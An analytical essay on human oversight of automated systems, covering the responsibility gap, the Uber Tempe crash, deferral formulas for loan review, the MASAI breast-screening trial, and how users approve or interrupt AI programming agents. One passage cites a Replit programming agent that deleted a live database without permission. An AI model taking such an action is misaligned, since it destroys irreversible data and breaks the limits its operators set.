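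In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, it would sometimes be unjust to blame anyone. People usually hold someone responsible for a machine's actions only if that person could have predicted and controlled them. If an ordinary machine fails, investigators can blame its maker for a defect or its operator for misusing it. But a learning machine can change its own rules as it works. If a rule it has changed causes harm, its maker didn't write that rule and its operator couldn't have predicted the harm.

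One reply is that people are often held responsible for things they can't predict. The law can make a dog's owner pay when the dog bites someone, even if it has never bitten anyone before. Legislators could treat learning machines the same way, which would settle who pays the victim but not who deserves blame. The gap in blame may still be smaller than Matthias thought, because people can blame a bank for choosing to install software it can't predict and taking that risk with other people's lives.

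The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a human operator who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and its makers.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a good test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to supervise the car, but was looking at her phone.

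The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited a second before braking, because Uber had designed it to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

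The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish's term only partly fits this case. Vasquez had more control than the pilots of the Lion Air 737 MAX, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash. She was at fault, and only she faced a criminal court. But Uber had given one person a monotonous monitoring job, which people are known to do badly, and had removed two of the safeguards that might have made up for her lapse.

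### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to tell whether people are really in charge of a system. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two tests:

1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. *Tracing*: at least one person in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that they can properly be held responsible for its effects.

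Neither test requires anybody to approve each action. A lift can pass both without an attendant. It stops when something blocks the door, which is what its designers and passengers want, and an engineer understands how it can fail. The Tempe car failed the tracking test because it couldn't respond properly to an obvious reason to brake. It is less clear whether it failed the tracing test. Some engineers knew that the software delayed braking, but Vasquez had to compensate for its weaknesses, so what she understood about them matters more than what the engineers knew.

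The tests are harder to apply to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone switches them on. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles probably passes, because it has a narrow kind of target, there is little time to react, and a trained crew decides when to turn it on. But a drone that searches a city for armed men has to recognise when a fighter drops his rifle and raises his hands, which is a decisive reason not to shoot him. The commander who launched the drone may also have no idea whom it will find.

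The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that armed robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, since they wouldn't shoot out of panic or revenge. If he is right, banning them could lead to more civilian deaths. *Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues against such weapons on the grounds that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or commander for an attack neither could predict, and pointless to punish the machine. A person killed by mistake also can't appeal, so the remedies that make automated lending tolerable aren't available.

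Even Huq thinks there may be an obligation to keep a human role in lethal drone strikes. Machines make it cheaper to use force, so governments may use it more often. If requiring a person slowed the strikes without seriously harming the war effort, he thinks it might be right to require one. This argument doesn't depend on the person making better decisions than the drone.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2025 their expert group considered a draft that referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which governments can read in different ways. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. It is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year, but as of early October there wasn't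 one.

### Oversight that lends cover

The public policy scholar Ben Green (2021) studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" human input. He found two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can say that a person is there to catch mistakes.

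Green thinks this lets agencies and vendors blame the people who use their software. In Detroit, after face recognition contributed to a wrongful arrest, the police could present the problem as bad detective work. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of a secret risk score in sentencing him. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could use such scores as long as they weren't the determining factor. This made the judge's discretion the main protection against a tool whose workings neither the judge nor Loomis could inspect.

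Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that a person can appear to be involved without having any influence. They separate appearance from reality, which gives four possibilities. In a bank, these might be:

| | Someone can change the result | Nobody can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to decide | An officer considers the case and signs | An officer signs whatever the software recommends |
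| Software appears to decide | Hidden staff answer through a chatbot | Software decides and the bank says so |

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call the top-right case *skeuomorphic humanity*, after design features that imitate an older object, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require a paper one. A customer may plead for an exception, but the clerk has no authority to make one. The bottom-left case is *faux automation*. Delivery robots on the Berkeley campus, for instance, seemed to steer themselves, but workers in Colombia sent them directions every five to ten seconds.

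Both mismatches make a decision harder to contest, because people misunderstand who made it. They also weaken public debate. Voters can't discuss whether to automate welfare decisions if officials' signatures give the impression that officials still make them.

Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits is a borderline case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes software that would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then draft a recommendation for a human referee to sign or revise. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. If that includes the referee's check, she probably could not read the evidence herself. The agency would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the software. This could help the agency find faults in the software, but it also gives a busy referee a reason to agree.

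*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. It notes that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission later withdrew, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This would have given companies an incentive to say that a human was involved without saying what the human did.

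Green would instead make institutions responsible for both the algorithm and its oversight. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Before Nevada relied on referees' signatures, this rule would have required it to test whether they could catch planted errors in five minutes.

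### What defenders of human review can answer

Defenders of human review can accept most of Green's evidence and still argue that review can work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the understanding and the power to intervene that Gaube and colleagues ask for, and enough self-control to act on her own judgement. She also has to want what the oversight is meant to achieve. The vehicle clerk lacked the power to intervene, and Vasquez was not paying attention. These failures show that organisations often provide bad review, but not that good review is impossible. Defenders do have to accept that a referee who understands each case may need most of the three hours that Nevada hoped to save.

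Chiodo and colleagues also point out that if the reviewer can only stop the process, the machine fairly clearly produced the result, but the whole calculation may be hidden from her. Giving her a larger role, in which she and the machine pass the work back and forth, reveals more about how the decision came about but makes it harder to say which of them was responsible for it. A bank could reduce this problem by recording who settled each point and by accepting liability itself instead of leaving it with the officer.

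Defenders of human review have a stronger case when it comes to appeals, because Green's evidence against such review is strongest for officials who sign hundreds of recommendations a day. Public approval of a system can't replace appeals, because voters may approve software that works well for most people but still leaves someone like Catherine Taylor without housing. For this reason, Kaminski and Urban want both general rules and a way for people to challenge decisions in their own cases.

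Relying on people to make decisions can also limit how much an organisation does. When officials had to investigate each suspected overpayment, the cost of their time restricted how many people an agency could pursue. Robodebt removed most of that cost. Huq accepts that human decisions can impose such a limit, but he thinks an individual right to a human decision is a poor way to secure it, since the people most at risk may be the least able to use that right. A legislature could limit an agency more reliably by capping how many automated debt notices it may send before someone outside the agency has checked a sample.

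Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to secure either accurate decisions or dignity. He still proposes keeping people involved, before, after and above the loop as well as in it. For the loan applicant, this could mean that borrowers' representatives help choose what the software may consider, that an officer who can reverse a refusal hears her appeal, and that a regulator can suspend the software if too many appeals succeed.

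## How a designer can draw the line

An appeal helps an applicant after a bank's software has refused her, but the bank has to decide beforehand which applications the software should settle and which a loan officer should see. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues gave early guidance on this kind of choice, known as function allocation, in a list they drew up in 1951 while studying air traffic control in the United States.

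### Lists and leftovers

The table condenses the version of Fitts's list in Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, an essay for engineers who run websites.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
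| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deduction, including calculation |
| Induction and judgement | Doing many different things at once |

The list compared people with "present-day machines", and some of its entries are now out of date. Software now stores far more than anybody can remember, and it finds patterns in medical scans. A designer could update the list, but she would still be assuming that she can divide a job into tasks and assign them to people or machines without changing the tasks.

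Other designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, an approach called the *left-over principle*. Kitchen Soap quotes Alphonse Chapanis, a pioneer of human factors, who thought it reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized". Erik Hollnagel and David Woods reply that this makes sense only if the machine will always work and never suddenly need an operator, and they doubt that such cases exist. In other cases, the operator gets the hard problems that Bainbridge described, along with chores that people do too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

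Sidney Dekker and Woods made a broader objection in their 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automating a task changes the work that remains. Suppose a loan officer used to read 40 ordinary applications and two odd ones a day, and software takes over the 40. She now spends her time on odd cases and has to learn which ones the software handles badly. She also gradually loses her sense of what an ordinary application looks like, which she relied on to recognise the odd ones.

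Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make a machine a good team player. That question is sensible for the job as a whole, but the bank can't use it to decide which of tomorrow's applications the officer should see.

### A rule for sending cases to a person

*Deferral* is a rule under which a system decides some cases itself and hands the rest to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow published the classic version in 1970 for pattern-recognition programs. His program leaves a case unclassified when its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for not classifying divided by the penalty for an error.

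Chow's rule puts a fixed price on handing over a case. A bank also needs to allow for a reviewer who makes mistakes. Let

- *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong about this case,
- *r* be the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error,
- *m* be the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer lets through, and
- *f* be the share of its correct answers that she spoils.

If the cost of one error counts as 1, leaving the case to the machine costs *p* on average. Reviewing it costs *r* for her time, *pm* for the errors she misses and (1 − *p*)*f* for the ones she adds. Review pays when *p* is larger than the sum of those three, which rearranges to

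*p*(1 − *m* + *f*) > *r* + *f*.

With a perfect reviewer, *m* and *f* are zero and the condition reduces to Chow's, *p* > *r*. Suppose a review costs 2 per cent as much as an error and the reviewer spoils 2 per cent of correct answers. If she is alert and misses only 20 per cent of the machine's errors, review is worthwhile once the machine's chance of error is above about 4.9 per cent. That threshold rises to 12.5 per cent for an inattentive reviewer who misses 70 per cent.

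In an invented example with 1,000 loans, the software has a 2 per cent chance of error on each of 900 loans and a 20 per cent chance on each of the other 100. An error costs 1,000, a review costs 20, and the officer is the inattentive one.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 0 | 38.0 | 38,000 |
| Review everything | 20,000 | 45.8 | 65,840 |
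| Review only the 100 hard loans | 2,000 | 33.6 | 35,600 |

Having the officer review every loan would be a bad policy even if she worked for free, because on the easy loans she reverses more good decisions than bad ones.

Sending her only the hard loans saves 2,400 compared with full automation. If she stayed alert, it would save 12,400 on the same 100 loans, about five times as much. Deferral may itself help keep her alert, because people watch less carefully when errors are rare. She would find an error in one file in five, compared with one in 26 if she read them all.

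The bank can't apply the rule unless its software can identify which cases are hard. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system also reported a confidence level, and the researchers looked for the cheapest way to get 76 per cent of the final answers right by passing some cases to a clinician. They then tested that policy, unchanged, on cases they had not used to choose it.

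Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were right 72.8 and 72.5 per cent of the time by themselves. To reach the target, the first needed a clinician to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the second only 29.6 per cent. A hospital that compared accuracy alone would have called it a tie and might have bought the system that needed a third more of its clinicians' time. (A target of 76 per cent is also low for medical work, and a stricter one could change the ranking.)

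### What the rule leaves out

The deferral rule counts every mistake as equally bad, which fails when one of them cannot be undone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a programming agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without permission, when nobody was supposed to change the code. A reviewer who wrongly blocks a deletion causes a short delay, but one who wrongly allows it may lose the data for good.

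To allow for this, let *h* be the cost of a needless stop divided by the cost of the machine's error. Review then pays when

*p*(1 − *m* + *fh*) > *r* + *fh*.

If a wrong deletion costs 100,000, a needless stop costs 50 and a review costs 20, even the inattentive reviewer is worth having once the machine's chance of error exceeds about 0.07 per cent, although the same reviewer was not worth having for a loan with a 10 per cent chance of error.

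The rule also treats errors as independent. A single fault in the software can make it refuse a thousand applicants before anybody notices, and the officer may make the same mistake as the software because both read the same file. Li and colleagues give the example of a scientific paper that cites a work that doesn't exist. The fake reference looks just like a real one, so rereading the paper or adding a second checker who reads only the paper doesn't help. Someone has to search for the cited work. Similarly, an officer who wants to catch a forged payslip may have to telephone the employer. A bank that measures *m* by planting obvious mistakes will be too optimistic about how often its officers catch mistakes of this kind.

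The formula also leaves out the loss of practice. An officer who sees only the 100 hard loans gets no experience of the other 900, and the bank gets no new evidence on whether the software errs on only 2 per cent of them. The bank could send her 50 of the easy loans, chosen at random. On the example's figures, this would cost an extra 1,680, which seems a fair price for keeping her in practice and checking the software.

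The software will also get about 18 of the 900 easy loans wrong with no officer involved, so the rule shouldn't determine who gets an appeal. The rule gives no weight to the act of choosing, so it is a poor guide for a husband picking his wife's present.

### Letting software decide how many people look

The MASAI trial was a large test of deferral in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Software scored the scans in one group from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and the score determined how many radiologists read each scan. One read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

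*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reported that, among the first 80,000 women, 92 per cent of the scans in the software group needed only one reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported results for all 106,000 women.

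| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared later, before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, without sending more healthy women for needless tests. The design fits the finding that people and AI do better together when each handles a different part of the task.

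Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* slightly overstates the result when it announces fewer missed cancers. The second row shows 12 per cent fewer cancers between screenings, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and it did. That is a good reason to accept fewer readings, but it doesn't prove that fewer women will develop cancer between screenings. The software group also had more *in situ* cancers (68 against 45), which have not spread and sometimes never would. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

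It is also hard to say which part of the design helped. The software chose the number of readers, showed them the risk score and, for scans scoring 8 or more, marked suspicious spots. Lång and colleagues tried to put automation bias to good use by showing readers the score, which they expected would make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones. This doesn't seem to have done harm in the trial, but nearly all the readers were experienced, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow with time.

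The deferral rule raises the question of whether anyone needs to read the safest scans. Among the first 40,000 women in the software group, about three-quarters had scans that scored 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. At 50 scans an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists would spend about 100 hours reading these scans for each cancer found. For scans scoring 10, they would spend a little over half an hour per cancer, even if two of them read each scan.

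A hospital might well decide to spend the 100 hours elsewhere. But a quarter of the women whom single readers called back had reported a symptom, such as a lump, and the software analysed only the images. If a hospital stopped reading low-risk scans, somebody would still have to follow up on the symptoms that women reported.

### Getting people to think first

The radiologists in MASAI had to look at the scan before the software's marks appeared. Designers call steps like this *cognitive forcing* because they make people think before they get the machine's answer.

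In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping ingredients, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to click to ask for it. People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others.

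Committing to a view first doesn't seem to be enough to make people learn. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina used the same kind of task in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). People who chose first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions than people without help, but learnt nothing measurable about nutrition. People who saw only the explanation, and had to work out the answer from it, made better decisions and also learnt. A bank that wants its officers to stay competent might therefore show them the relevant facts in a file without a recommendation.

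The extra effort can save more than it costs. Suppose that having the officer write down her own view first raises the cost of each review from 20 to 30 but reduces the share of errors she misses from 70 to 50 per cent. The total cost of the 100 hard loans then falls from 17,600 to 14,600. On the easy loans, review would still do harm, and it would cost more. An officer who has written down a wrong answer may also defend it, which would raise *f*, so the bank should measure both kinds of mistake before it adopts the design.

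*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI, then look into any disagreement between the two. It has no evidence yet that patients would do better.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents often ask for permission before they act, and Mitchell and colleagues feared that users would approve these requests without much thought.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people oversee Claude Code, its programming agent. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a post for investment professionals, reproduces the main findings. New users had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions. For users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9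 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

So experienced users tended to move from being in the loop to being on the loop, checking fewer steps in advance and stepping in more often while the agent worked. This may be a sensible use of attention, but the figures don't show that the interruptions caught anything dangerous, since a user may interrupt just to add a detail. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes Anthropic's caution that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the change may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

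Users approve nearly all the requests they do get. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an approval rate of 93 per cent, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Both are secondary accounts, but either rate is high enough to make people suspect rubber-stamping.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether a user is reviewing requests carefully, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A careful user who blocks 16 of them and 14 harmless ones approves 97 per cent of requests, as does a careless user who blocks 2 dangerous requests and 28 harmless ones. To tell these users apart, a company would have to plant test requests that ought to be refused and count how many each user approves.

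If the problem is too many requests, the developer can ask for fewer and choose them better. Li and colleagues suggest checking at intervals during a long task, and always before an action that can't be undone. Let *c* be the chance that the agent gets a step right if all the earlier ones were right, and *t* the chance of a fault-free stretch that the user insists on. The longest stretch between checks is then the largest whole number *L* for which

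*c*^*L* ≥ *t*.

If the agent gets 95 per cent of steps right and the user will accept an even chance of a stretch without errors, *L* is 13. At 99 per cent, *L* is 68. The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of *c*, which may be worse on unfamiliar work. Li and colleagues also assume that whoever checks the work nearly always corrects any errors, which is optimistic when that person has been approving steps for hours.

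Luo and Leon-Garcia propose in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) that developers declare in advance what an agent may do, and that separate software enforce these limits and pause for permission at chosen points. A user could let an agent edit files in one folder, forbid it to touch the live database, and require a person's approval before it sends an email. She would then make one careful decision about each kind of action instead of what might be hundreds of hurried ones. The system is only a prototype so far, and the user still has to foresee which kinds of action matter.

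### A scoring system for whole jobs

Deferral sorts the cases within a job, but a bank also has to decide whether to automate the job at all. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) offers a protocol for that decision. Its authors work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, although they say their numbers are not the bank's official policy. An analyst fills in a 40-field form, and the job then has to pass five gates in order and a final check.

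| Gate | The job passes if | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation brings a net benefit of at least 15% | A person keeps the job |
| Loss of know-how | The risk score is below 0.70 | A person keeps the job |
| Loss of resilience | The risk score is below 0.70 | A person keeps the job |
| Regulatory exposure | The risk score is below 0.70 | Software acts and a person supervises |
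| Loss of trust | The risk score is below 0.70 | Software assists and a person decides |
| Weighted average of the four risks | The average is below 0.60 | Software acts and a person supervises |

Each risk score is a weighted sum. For know-how it is

0.4 × (1 − *k*) + 0.3 × *i* + 0.3 × *e*,

where *k* measures how far someone could write the job down as rules, *i* how hard the expertise would be to rebuild, and *e* how much damage errors would do. A senior job with values of 0.41, 0.44 and 0.64 scores 0.56 and passes.

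Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four imaginary jobs that an ordinary calculation of savings would favor automating. Under the protocol, invoice entry is automated, but a person stays in charge of coaching managers because of the effect on trust. People also continue to sort out urgent faults in live systems, to protect resilience, and review major technical designs, to preserve know-how.

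The protocol is useful because it makes a bank consider lost skill before buying the software, and because it states the weights openly, so that people can dispute them. But several of its details would lead to bad decisions.

One of the resilience formulas seems to be reversed. The paper's reason for the gate is that people catch new problems that automated systems all miss together. Yet in an appendix, a job gets 0.8 on one component if the person doing it does not detect new threats and 0.2 if they do, and a higher score protects the job from automation. For example, the job of sorting urgent faults might have no manual fallback, a one-hour tolerance for downtime and five systems that depend on it. These formulas give at least 0.81 if the person doing it never notices new threats, so she keeps the job, but if she does notice them and escalates fewer than about 30 per cent of cases, the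 score is below 0.70 and the job moves a step closer to automation.

Another problem is that the order of the gates can give a person less control when a decision carries an extra risk. Going by the paper's examples, the job of a British bank adviser who approves loans face to face would fail both the regulatory gate and the trust gate. The analyst would stop at the regulatory gate and let software act under supervision. If the job failed only the trust gate, the adviser would keep the decision.

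The protocol also doesn't directly compare how well people and machines make a decision. An organisation may count higher quality as part of the net benefit, but only if it can put a price on it. The analyst then rates how much expert judgement a job needs on a scale of 1 to 5, and a higher rating makes the job count as riskier to automate. In Meehl's day, clinicians would have given their own forecasts a 5, even though a simple formula did as well or better. A bank could therefore use the protocol to keep people in a job they do badly, and their mistakes would harm its customers.

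For processes with several tasks, the protocol issues a warning when automated tasks take up 80 per cent or more of the working time. It drops the warning if a regulator requires a person at some point in the process. But that person may not be able to catch errors or run the process if the software fails, so a bank that relied on the exception could have someone signing off without having a real fallback.

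Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge the lack of evidence for their protocol. The weights and thresholds come from discussions among their own experts, and they have no results yet from a study of past decisions. They show that thresholds could rise by at least 14 per cent without changing the outcome for the three jobs that people keep. That is reassuring about the thresholds, but two analysts might still fill in the form differently, and nobody has measured how often they do. The protocol is useful as a list of things to discuss, but treating its scores as measurements would be a mistake.

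### Who chooses what to automate

To use any of these methods, somebody has to say how bad each kind of error is. If the bank alone decides how bad a wrong refusal is, it also decides which refusals are worth checking.

Li and colleagues argue that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise a system's goals, even if machines do all the routine work and checking. Their mathematics shows that a monitor that reads only the system's own records can't detect some errors. A database might supply the missing facts as well as a person could, so this result doesn't establish that people must keep the authority. That claim is nearly true by definition, because the discussion is limited to systems that serve human purposes. It also leaves open which people should have the authority.

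End users should usually decide whether to automate choices that mainly affect them. Someone who wants an assistant to plan her meals can say so, and stop it when she likes. People subject to an institution's decisions are in a weaker position. Someone who needs a loan can't easily refuse the bank's terms, so her agreement to automated scoring may mean only that she had no alternative. Letting borrowers' representatives argue about how much weight the bank gives to wrongly refusing a loan would be more useful than asking for her consent. Loan officers should have a say too, since they know where the software fails, but they shouldn't be able to veto changes that would protect applicants from the officers' own mistakes.

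In MASAI, women could opt out and have two radiologists read their scans as usual, but only 127 of the first 80,160 did. That is weak evidence that the others approved, because people in the pension studies often stayed with the default, though many of the women may have been glad to take part. Lund University says that women notice no difference at the examination and that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the system. Women can't object to a change they don't notice, so a region that makes the system routine should keep telling them about it.

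Being able to reverse automation matters as much as consent. For an individual, this can mean an off switch or an appeal. An organisation also needs people who can still do the work. If a region responds to the fall in readings by training fewer radiologists, it may have nobody to resume double reading when the software goes wrong. *When Not to Automate* measures the difficulty of reversal only in money and gives the maximum score at 500,000 euros, but an experienced radiologist can't be trained in a month at any price. Before cutting staff, a hospital or bank should work out how long it would take to return to the old system, and occasionally run that system for a day.

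Whether a job should be automated can change, so the decision needs regular review. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose reviewing automated jobs every three months and preserved jobs every year. An important software update should also trigger a review, because it can change *p* suddenly, while *m* may rise gradually as officers get used to a reliable machine. Reviews should be able to restore human checks as well as remove them, because a bank that only considers removing checks will eventually have none.

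Cost gives firms a reason to cut human checks. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running one bank's customer-service agent. A rival that halved its checks would cut that cost by more than a third. This second-hand evidence suggests a motive but doesn't show that banks are dropping checks that work.

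The motive is strongest when other people bear the cost of mistakes. In the loan example, suppose the bank bears only 200 of the 1,000 that an error costs, and applicants bear the rest. A review that costs 20 then costs the bank a tenth as much as an error, up from a fiftieth. The error rate above which the bank would gain from an inattentive officer's review rises from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent. The bank would stop reviewing even the hard loans, although reviewing them saves 2,400 overall. A competitor that kept reviewing them for the applicants' sake would have higher costs.

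Regulators can change this by making banks pay for the harm they do to applicants, or by requiring the same checks of every lender, so that none loses business by doing them. A rule that only requires a human reviewer would favour whichever bank paid the least for someone to sign off. A better rule would make each bank plant errors among its hard cases and publish the share its reviewers catch.
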